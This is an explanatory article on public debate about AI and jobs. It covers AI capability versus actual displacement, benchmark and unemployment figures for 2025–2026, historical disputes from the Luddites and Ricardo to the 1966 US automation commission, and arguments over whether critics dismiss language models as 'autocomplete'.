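# Labour politics, anti-work sentiment and the public debate about AI

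## What AI can do, what it does to jobs, and who gets the gains

The public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and work grew quickly after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write, summarise, translate and produce computer code. These abilities overlap with much paid office work, so arguments about AI became tied to labour politics, the much older conflict over pay, working conditions and the bargaining power of employees. The debate mixes questions about what AI systems can do, how their use affects jobs and who should receive the gains.

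Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. Engineers who agree that a system drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer may disagree about whether law firms will hire fewer juniors. Even if they agree that firms will, they may disagree about whether the partners, the clients or the juniors who missed out should get the money saved. A person who thinks little of AI can also consistently expect heavy job losses, because managers can replace staff with software that does their work badly. And if nobody loses a job, software that lets the same staff produce more still creates gains to be divided between wages, profits and lower prices.

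*Capability* means what an AI system can do when tested on a defined task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task at work. *Displacement* means losing a job, hours or pay because a machine does the work. *Distributional politics* means political conflict over who gains and who loses when the economy changes.

### From capability to displacement

After an AI system succeeds in a test, several decisions by different people, including the decision to adopt it, must follow before anyone loses a job. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which uses a large Gallup panel of American workers, found that roughly a quarter of the Democrats and Republicans in the panel used AI at work at least weekly at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, and that some 13% to 14% thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years.

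Workers' preferences affect the adoption of AI, though employers need not follow them. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their occupations, and asked 52 AI specialists how well the systems of early 2025 could handle the same tasks. The workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work. They wanted to keep doing some other tasks themselves, even though the specialists rated AI as capable of them.

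Cost and law also affect whether firms replace workers with AI. A firm has little reason to buy software that costs more than the employee, and a statute may require a licensed person to sign a document no matter how well a program can draft it.

The amount of work left for people also depends on demand for the product. A translation agency might spend 100 hours on 100 documents before AI halves the time each one takes. If the agency then cuts its prices and orders rise to 250, its translators have 125 hours of work, more than before. If orders rise only to 150, they have 75 hours. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, contrasts the growth of AI capability with possible growth in human comparative advantage, meaning the work in which people keep the greatest relative edge and into which they could move.

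Managers make the final decision about how AI affects jobs. They may dismiss people, leave posts empty when someone resigns, shorten hours or assign different work. They may also cut jobs because of a sales pitch, before they know whether the software works.

### Task exposure

Economists often try to predict job displacement by measuring *task exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. For example, a lettings assistant might have ten tasks. The six desk tasks are answering emails from prospective tenants, writing advertisements, booking viewings, checking references, drafting tenancy agreements and logging repair requests. The other four are showing people round flats, telephoning tenants who owe rent, inspecting flats when tenants leave and settling deposit disputes. If AI can do or speed up only the six desk tasks, the occupation's task exposure is 60%.

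Exposure of 60% does not mean that 60% of lettings assistants will lose their jobs. Suppose the six desk tasks take 12 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI halves that time, each assistant gains six hours, and an agency with ten assistants gains 60 hours a week, the equivalent of one and a half jobs. If AI does the six tasks unaided, the agency gains 120 hours, or three jobs. Exposure is 60% in both cases. The owner might then dismiss somebody, take on more flats with the same staff, or shorten everyone's hours on full pay.

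Estimates for real occupations work on the same principle. Bloom and Makridis cite a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for around 80% of American workers, and half or more for nearly a fifth. Headlines have sometimes presented such estimates as forecasts of job loss. Early studies of actual employment and pay, which Bloom and Makridis also review, have had mixed results. Research on Denmark found almost no effect on earnings or hours over the first two years of chatbot use, and an American study found modest gains in jobs and wages through 2024. Another American study found a relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, though economists still dispute this result.

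### A test of paid work, and the unemployment rate

The test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real work than most tests of AI. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people by the job. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, video games and data analysis. The professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours on each and charged a median of $200. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools, receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people compare the result with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

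On the index developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025, or six projects in 240. Within eight months Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic announced a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better equipment accounts for some of the rise since 2025. For its mid-2026 tests the Center allowed each agent up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the work before delivery.

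The 41.3% score is not a share of all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need conversation with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. They also excluded physical work and some kinds of programming. The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's success rate did not fall as the human working time rose, so the jobs that are quickest for people will not necessarily be the next ones AI can do. In its mid-2026 tests, agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music.

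The index allows a rough calculation for the cost step. Trying an agent first saves money on average when the attempt costs less than the chance of success multiplied by the price of hiring a human. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Claude Fable 5 at $150 per project. The average human price was $633, far above the $200 median because a few projects cost thousands of dollars. At the average price, an attempt with a 15.8% chance of success is worth about $100 to the client, which is less than the cap, while one with a 41.3% chance is worth about $261. At the median price, even the higher chance makes an attempt worth only $83. Real clients would do somewhat better, since many attempts cost less than the cap and clients can choose projects that suit the agent, but they would also have to pay someone to check the work.

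US unemployment fell from 4.6% in November 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2025) to 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a different kind of measure, rose more than sixteenfold.

| | Remote Labor Index | US unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
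| What it measures | Share of 240 freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a professional | Share of the labour force without any work, available for it and looking |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.5% (October) | 4.6% (November) |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| What it leaves out | Whether any client uses the agent; work with clients or in teams | Lost hours and pay; people who have stopped looking; causes |

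The right-hand column does not show that jobs are safe. By the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a freelancer who loses nine out of ten clients but does a single paid job in the survey week still counts as employed. In October 2026, 4.8 million Americans were working part time because they could not get full-time hours, and another 6.0 million wanted a job but were outside the labour force. The official count of 7.1 million unemployed included neither group. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November because some 178,000 people left the labour force, while employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, a change well within the survey's margin of error. According to Rainey, Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak".

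The Bureau's household survey normally asks about the week that contains the 12th of the month. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, so employers had almost no time to act on the 41.3% figure before the government counted the unemployed.

The left-hand column doesn't prove that jobs will disappear, because an agent can pass a test without any client hiring it. AI also creates some work. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping American manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

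Better evidence comes from Upwork, the freelance market that supplied most of the test projects. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They found that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Clients also paid less attention to education, experience and ratings, and more to price. This is displacement, but it is barely visible in national figures. Even if every freelancer in the study had lost all their work and looked for a job, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.03 percentage points.

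The 7% fall also happened while the best published automation rates were still below 5%. A client may be able to replace a translator with a chatbot and a few minutes' work on a short document, even if no agent could finish an 11-hour project alone. Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but postings across the whole marketplace fell by 19.1%, so AI need not explain all of the entry-level decline. Other freelancers have gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects.

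### Who should receive the gains

Even if everyone agreed on how much freelance work AI had displaced, they could still disagree about whether the freelancers deserve compensation and who should pay it. Employment figures cannot settle these questions, because a country can have plenty of jobs and still divide its income in ways that workers resent. American unemployment was low in the year to November 2026, but hourly wages rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%. Rainey's figures do not show that AI caused this loss of buying power.

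*Redistribution proposals* are plans to spread the gains from automation, for instance through a tax on automation or a public stake in AI companies. The best known is *universal basic income* (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement. Some supporters have nothing against jobs and want a basic income as insurance for workers who lose theirs.

*Anti-work* is the view that paid employment as now organised is harmful or unfree, and that people should refuse it, reduce it or abolish it. The related *post-work* view is that societies should use automation to free people from the need to hold a job. People often hold both views, but a person can object to employment whatever machines can do. The post-work goal requires machines that can do much of the work and a political settlement that pays people who no longer do it.

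Four views dominate the argument. Some critics hold that labour politics has led people to underrate AI. Labour critics answer that the effect on workers is the right place to start. Anti-work and post-work writers welcome the end of jobs, while several company leaders predict mass job loss and propose to share the wealth. They disagree about whether fear for jobs drives hostility to AI, whether warnings of job loss change what people want from government, whether politics changes beliefs about what AI can do, and how these disputes affect discussion among experts.

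## Earlier disputes over machines and jobs, 1811 to 1966

People argued about machines, jobs and how to divide the gains long before ChatGPT. British textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, and a quarrel among economists followed. Americans blamed invention for mass unemployment in the 1930s and feared office computers in the 1950s and 1960s. Each time, the conflict over jobs affected what experts would say in public, and forecasts about machines often differed in accuracy from forecasts about work.

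### The Luddites

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines and threatened the owners between 1811 and 1817. Binfield (2004) explains in *Writings of the Luddites* that they objected to employers who used particular machines to cut wages and sell inferior goods, although their name now refers to people who dislike technology.

The complaints varied by trade. In Nottinghamshire, framework knitters made stockings in one piece. Some employers used wide frames to make large amounts of cheap material, which was then cut up and sewn into stockings. The knitters attacked these frames and also objected to "colts", workers who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed the nap from woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The shearing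 frame let less experienced people do this work, and mill owners bought it even though it could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth. Around Manchester, weavers faced steam-powered looms and falling pay.

The knitters had few legal ways to resist. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, Parliament had repealed many laws that regulated wages and apprenticeship, and in 1799 it banned trade unions. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters also tried ordinary bargaining, but public negotiations with their employers in December 1811 failed to restore earlier rates of pay.

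Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent soldiers and spies. In January 1813 it hanged George Mellor and others after the murder of a Yorkshire mill owner. The movement also weakened after the government lifted wartime trade restrictions that had closed export markets, food prices eased and some employers made concessions. Binfield takes this as evidence that machinery alone was not the main cause of the anger. The timing fits his view, but repression and relief came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

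### Ricardo changes his mind

Most economists of the day believed that machines helped everyone. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, was also a member of Parliament. Cannan's *Ricardo in Parliament* quotes him telling the House of Commons in December 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Six months later Ricardo opposed a member who wanted to tax power looms to help hand weavers.

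He reasoned that a machine frees capital as well as workers. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and customers buy only twice as many, some stocking makers lose their jobs. But the employer still has the money that used to pay them and wants to earn a profit on it, so he or somebody else will use it to hire them for other work. Meanwhile everyone pays less for stockings.

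In 1821 Ricardo withdrew the part of this argument that concerned workers, in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had assumed that when a country's *net produce* (its profits and rents) rises, its *gross produce* (everything it makes) rises too. He now saw that the gross produce, which wages come out of, could fall while profits held steady.

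His example is a capitalist with £20,000 who runs a farm and makes necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 on wages. In an ordinary year his workers produce food and goods worth £15,000. This replaces the £13,000 and leaves him a profit of £2,000, or 10% of his capital.

One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce food and goods worth the same amount. His total capital is as large as before, but more of it is tied up in equipment. After taking his usual £2,000 for himself, he has only £5,500 left to pay wages the following year.

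| | Ordinary year | Building year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500, plus the machine | £7,500 |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

If each worker earned £25 a year (a figure added here for illustration), the capitalist would employ 520 people in the first two years and 220 in the third. His profit stays the same in money terms and buys more if the machine makes goods cheaper, so he has a reason to build the machine even though the country as a whole ends up with less to consume.

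Workers believed that machinery often harmed them, and Ricardo concluded that this belief was "not founded on prejudice and error". He qualified this by explaining that he had imagined a sudden invention for clarity, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and those savings would in time employ some or all of the displaced workers. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

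### McCulloch's letter

John Ramsay McCulloch, a Scottish economist and Ricardo's most loyal follower, had just published an article praising machinery when he wrote to Ricardo in dismay on 5 June 1821. In the letter, which survives in Ricardo's published correspondence, he wrote that if Ricardo's reasoning was sound, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book". He meant this as proof that the reasoning must be wrong, not as a defence of the Luddites.

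McCulloch objected partly to how publicly Ricardo had changed his mind. He agreed that Ricardo should give up an opinion he no longer believed, but saw no need for "a formal recantation". He complained that opponents of machinery would cite Ricardo's authority, and that people who already thought economics a sham would feel vindicated.

McCulloch also objected on economic grounds, arguing that employers install a machine only if it makes goods more cheaply, and that cheaper goods benefit every class. He added that Ricardo had not shown that machinery had ever reduced total output, or said how long the machine in his example would last.

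In his reply of 18 June, Ricardo accepted that a machine lasting only one year would not reduce the demand for labour, because each year's output would have to cover its whole cost. The owner of a machine that lasts ten years needs to recover only a fraction of its cost each year, and so can prosper on a smaller output. Ricardo agreed that cheaper goods benefit buyers, but pointed out that workers who have lost their wages can buy less.

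In his second example, a manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth worth £2 a yard, pays 9,000 yards' worth in wages and keeps 1,000 yards, or £2,000. With a machine he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500 of them. Even if the price falls to £1 10s, his share is worth £2,250, an eighth more than before. The workers' share falls from 9,000 yards to 1,500.

McCulloch answered that the price could not fall in this way, because if manufacturers made less cloth, buyers would compete for it and push the price up. He concluded that a machine that lowered prices could not also have lowered output. Neither he nor Ricardo persuaded the other. Economists including Hayek, Hicks, Kaldor and Samuelson returned to Ricardo's chapter in the twentieth century (Freni and Salvadori, 2019, *Ricardo on machinery*).

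The history of cotton supports part of each argument. Output fell in Ricardo's example, but cotton textiles grew into one of the largest sectors of the British economy. Even so, weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Weavers had gained at first, when spinning machines made yarn cheap, as MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts. Then factory looms took over weaving, and the hand weavers' pay and conditions deteriorated. Machines did make more cloth at a lower price, as McCulloch argued, but the weavers' losses contradict his claim that every class must benefit.

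How much the textile workers' distress influenced Ricardo's change of mind is less certain. Acemoglu and Johnson consider it the likely cause, while the Stone Center's summary presents it as the established cause. Ricardo himself said, in both the chapter and his letters, that he changed his mind because he had found a mistake in his theory.

### Technological unemployment and Technocracy

The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant the unemployment that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes thought this unemployment would be temporary, but by 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and many Americans doubted that he was right.

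Howard Scott, the leader of the Technocracy movement, presented himself as an engineer. With colleagues at Columbia University in New York, he collected figures on output, employment and energy use in American industry, and the press covered the project extensively in late 1932. Scott argued that machines had made much human labour unnecessary and that an economy based on wages could no longer work, because people without wages could not buy what the machines made. He wanted engineers to run industry and certificates based on energy to replace money.

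In one of his best-known claims, Scott said that a worker in a modern brick plant could make 400,000 bricks a day, nearly 900 times as many as a traditional brickmaker. Critics checked such claims against census returns and working factories and found many far too high. Journalists discovered that he had exaggerated his qualifications. In January 1933 radio stations across the country carried a rambling speech he gave at a New York hotel. Within days his main academic ally, the Columbia engineer Walter Rautenstrauch, broke with him, and the movement lost most of its public standing.

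Its collapse did not end the suspicion of science. In 1927 an English bishop had suggested that scientists take a ten-year holiday, and the Depression gave such ideas a wider audience. Leading American scientists, including Karl Compton, the physicist who ran the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, responded that research created jobs. They pointed to industries that had hardly existed a generation earlier, such as cars, radio and electrical goods. Physicists took part in a public meeting on this theme in New York in February 1934.

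These industries employed many people, but that did not show whether invention had created more jobs than it destroyed, or whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. Compton was also asking the federal government for research money, so he had a reason to present science as a cure for unemployment. He was more careful in *The Bogey of Technological Unemployment*, a 1938 essay in his institute's magazine, *Technology Review*. There he called technological unemployment a myth for industry as a whole but a serious matter for an individual worker, or for a town whose mill had closed.

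Unemployment was still around 14% in 1940. It fell to about 1% in 1944, when the government was spending heavily on the war and had millions of people in the armed forces. Industry had not become less mechanised in those four years, so a shortage of spending explains the Depression's unemployment better than a surplus of machines. But the Technocrats were partly right about industry, though Scott's productivity figures were unreliable. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that American productivity grew unusually fast in the 1930s.

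### Giant brains and IBM's reassurance

The next wave of alarm concerned office work. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, the first popular book about electronic computers. He defined thinking broadly. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, he counted any machine that handled information, moved it from one part to another and could flexibly control the order of its operations. He gave readers instructions for building such a machine from switching relays, two light bulbs and two paper-tape readers.

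Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, quotes a 1950s *Collier's* headline, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and a *Fortune* forecast that "office robots" would remove people from clerical work. Before buying a computer, a company usually sent in efficiency experts, who asked employees to explain the routine parts of their jobs. Managers promised that nobody would be dismissed, but many employees did not believe them, according to the historian Charles Yood. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes his research in IBM's archives.

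IBM, the largest computer maker, and the rest of the industry answered with a publicity campaign that included testimony to Congress. IBM also helped sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy in which Spencer Tracy installs a computer in a broadcasting company's reference library. Katharine Hepburn, the head librarian, suspects that it will replace her staff. IBM lent the equipment and trained operators for the film. The computer malfunctions when a technician misspells "Corfu", and somebody repairs it with a hairpin. The librarians keep their jobs. Ensmenger points out that the company in the film also has a computer in its payroll department, where no heroine defends the clerks.

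The fears proved largely unwarranted. Yood cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies that had installed large computers. Of the 2,800 employees affected, the companies laid off nine, or about 0.3%. Yood cautions that this figure understates the change, because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. Companies could therefore cut jobs without layoffs, at the expense of people they never hired. Ensmenger likewise finds that computers did not displace workers on a large scale in this period, except in a few occupations, and that most resistance came from managers who feared losing control.

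The promises to employers proved exaggerated too. The number of computers in use in the United States rose from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970, but in 1968 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that computer projects were in trouble at all but a few exceptional companies. Companies had found payroll much easier to automate than decisions.

### Did frightened customers end IBM's AI research?

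IBM employees were among the founders of AI. Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the company's 701 computer, helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. His colleagues wrote programs that played checkers and chess and proved theorems in geometry. According to a popular story, IBM then abandoned this work because it scared customers.

Rozek (2014) writes in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O* that participants in the 1956 workshop forecast that machines would do any human work within 20 years. He says that orders for the IBM 701 dried up, IBM suspended its AI research, and its salesmen told customers that computers "can only do what we program them to do". He gives no source, and two details look wrong. The forecast closely matches one that Herbert Simon published in 1965. The 701 was already an old model by 1956, and IBM had begun to replace it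 with the 704.

*Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article by a researcher at NCCU, a Taiwanese university, quotes a better source for part of the story, Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. McCorduck wrote that stockholders challenged IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., over money spent on games. Sales executives also worried that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so the company set out to portray the computer as a "quick moron". The article cites a 1993 history by Daniel Crevier for the claim that IBM then stopped its AI projects.

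The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an American study of how governments and companies paid for computing research, confirms that IBM's interest in AI cooled. An internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field, though work on checkers and chess continued. The study does not mention frightened customers in its account of this decision. McCorduck's history supports the claims that sales staff were anxious and that there was a campaign, but it remains unconfirmed that customers cancelled orders or that their fear was the main reason for the cut in research.

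The slogan goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, and some of IBM's own specialists held a serious version of it. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune*, interviewed Arthur Samuel, an IBM consultant whose checkers program had learned to beat him consistently. Samuel insisted that a machine could do nothing until somebody had shown it how to proceed. That was accurate about how his program worked, but it gave workers little protection, because a clerk whose job consisted of following written rules could lose it to a machine that did only what it was told.

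### The Triple Revolution and the 1966 commission

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The committee argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour, and so would break the link between jobs and income. It asked the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right. It also wanted large public programmes in education, housing and transport to help people through the change.

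Burck dismissed the committee in *Fortune* as one of several "offbeat groups". He expected computers to sustain economic growth without a surge in unemployment.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had more faith in the machines than almost anyone but did not expect them to cause mass unemployment, so neither side found his position easy to use. In 1957 he forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Burck found that he still stood by this in 1964, when no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In a 1966 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he argued that the world's economic problems came from scarcity, and that worrying about automation distracted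 people from poverty, population growth and nuclear weapons.

He relied on comparative advantage, which Clark returned to in 2026. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or give 20 haircuts in a day, while a person can process ten invoices or give ten haircuts. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five invoices for each haircut, while a person gives up only one. So while machines are scarce, more gets done if they process invoices and people cut hair. The argument's weak point is pay. A machine can give ten haircuts in half a day, so no employer will pay a barber more for a day's work than it costs to run a machine for half a day. If machines become very cheap, people may still find work, but at wages too low to live on.

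In 1964 Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Watson of IBM, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and the economist Robert Solow. In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission found that productivity growth had risen from about 2% a year before the Second World War to about 3% after it. This was not the break with the past that the Triple Revolution committee had described. Rejecting the committee's forecast, the commission concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not the need for work, and blamed persistent unemployment mainly on weak demand. It recognised that particular workers and places would suffer, and recommended a more modest form of the committee's remedy, with public jobs for people who could not find other work and a floor under family incomes.

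American unemployment averaged 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969, so the Triple Revolution committee's forecast failed for that period. Simon's technical forecasts also failed. No computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. His expectation about jobs held, but no one built a machine able to do all human work, which was the hard case for his argument.

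### What carries over to AI

In all these disputes, experts considered who would use a technical claim. McCulloch wanted Ricardo to change his mind quietly, physicists under attack promised jobs, and IBM's sales staff belittled their own product. The public had reason to discount statements from people with something to sell or defend, though this did not make the statements false. The cotton episode also shows how long harm to one trade can last. The handloom weavers waited decades for relief, and neither the growth of the cotton industry nor the later general rise in British living standards helped them much.

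The companies' incentives have partly reversed. IBM reassured office workers, whereas several leaders of AI companies now predict mass job loss and propose new forms of income support. Some current critics of the industry proudly call themselves Luddites. IBM's slogan is much less convincing now because modern AI systems learn patterns from large collections of data, which the column in Communications of the ACM calls a profound break with earlier approaches, and their developers often cannot foresee what they will be able to do.

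AI is also spreading faster than computers did in the 1960s, when adoption was slow enough that many companies shrank departments by not replacing people who left. If employers replace staff with AI as quickly as American workers took it up after ChatGPT appeared, normal turnover may not be enough to avoid layoffs.

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist employs as many people as ever while they build the machine, and the dismissals come a year later. Investment in AI is now creating jobs in American factories, but these jobs come from building the equipment, so Ricardo's example suggests they are poor evidence of what will happen once it is in use.

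Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from the history of the cotton industry that automation can raise wages if it also brings new tasks that make workers more productive, or if related industries hire enough additional people. They add that even then, wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot press for a share of the gains. Trade unions were illegal when the Luddites were breaking frames. Roughly a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, when offices installed their first computers, and about a tenth do today.

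## The view that labour politics has led people to underrate AI

Some critics believe that parts of the political left underrate what AI can do because they distrust the companies that sell it and the employers who want to use it against workers. In their view, the movement with the longest record of defending people against displacement has, ironically, convinced itself that AI doesn't work, and so has few plans in case it does.

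Dan Kagan-Kans made this case in early 2026 in *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI newsletter Transformer. He argues that much of the left dislikes AI and therefore ignores it, though he accepts that people may have good reasons to hate it. He mostly criticises magazines, academics and online commentators, and exempts politicians such as the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders.

### The "autocomplete" description

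Kagan-Kans found versions of the comparison between AI and autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message, in four left-leaning American magazines. A writer in *The New Republic* said that chatbots simply predict the next word and cannot think. One in *The Nation* said that AI knows things only as a calculator does. *The New York Review of Books* published a description of chatbots as plagiarists rearranging fragments of old text, and *N+1* said they had "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no judgement or intelligence. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow uses the term "spicy autocomplete".

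Kagan-Kans traces the idea to universities, and above all to the linguist Emily Bender. She and three colleagues wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without understanding what the words refer to. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Kagan-Kans focuses on the words "in principle" because they imply that no improvement in performance could count against the claim. He considers the claim a philosophical position about what "meaning" is, and thinks most people who repeat it mistake it for a technical finding about capability.

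For workers, whether a program can do a task matters much more than whether it understands the task. If a program drafts a sound tenancy agreement, the lettings assistant who used to draft it is in the same position whether or not the program understands what a tenancy is.

### What predicting the next word involves

Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text to predict each next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it. The model gives every possible token a probability. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty.

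Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The three items cost £4, £7 and £12, so the bill came to £". A model that has learned only that some number usually follows might spread its probability over many numbers and give "23" a probability of 1%, for a penalty of about 4.6. A model that can add might give it 90%, for a penalty of about 0.1. Nobody told the model to learn addition, but learning it is the best way to reduce the penalty on sentences like this one. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a case history that begins with a bat farmer's cough. A weak model predicts "fever" because the two words often appear together. To keep improving on thousands of such histories, a model eventually needs something like a theory of the disease.

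A model that works one word at a time can still look further than one word ahead. The probability of a whole page is the product of the probabilities of each word given all the words before it, so a model that got every word's probability right would also get the page's probability right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this to long passages from imperfect models. If some test could distinguish a model's passages from the text it trained on, developers could use that test to improve its next-word predictions. A model whose predictions cannot be improved this way must therefore write passages that pass the test.

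The theorem concerns how well a model matches human writing, so it gives no reason to expect the model to surpass the people who wrote the text. Next-word prediction also has known weaknesses. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) traces several faults of language models to it, including the way early mistakes accumulate, and notes that the most likely next word need not begin the most likely sentence. Suppose a model's reply has a 60% chance of starting with "Possibly", followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and a 40% chance of being just "No". Each "Possibly" reply has a 6% chance, so "No" is by far the most likely reply, but a program that always picks the most likely next word will start with "Possibly".

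Experiments on what models learn have had mixed results. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites artificial tasks on which models learned only what helped with the next word, and several studies in which models formed internal "world models" or anticipated words well beyond the next one. In the best-known of these studies, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a record of the state of the board inside it.

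The philosophers Millière and Buckner call the general mistake the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Critics commit it when they argue that a system cannot have some ability because its workings can be described in mundane terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. To rule out the ability, critics would also have to show that nothing fitting the description could have it.

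Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a similar point with evolution in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing long division is not thinking about either. His example from AI is an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is strictly a next-token task. The researchers found that the model represents counts along curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates the curves to compare the counts. A table of which word usually follows which would contain no such structure. Alexander also suggests that brains learn largely by predicting their next sensation. That claim is more contested, but his main point doesn't depend on it.

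### What later training adds

The journalist Kelsey Piper demonstrated the difference between a bare text predictor and a finished product in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She installed GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had received only the first stage of training, and asked it who was president in 1880. It continued her sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. In its training text, a phrase like hers was more often the start of a longer sentence than a question followed by an answer.

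Developers turn such a model into an assistant by first training it on examples of instructions followed well. Then people rank several of its answers to the same request, a second program learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that the second program scores highly. More recent training also rewards models for working through a problem in steps. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) emphasises that these stages change the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge, so they do much more than add a polite filter.

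Companies then connect the model to tools. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without database access scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The underlying model still produced one token at a time, but some of those tokens were requests to a database.

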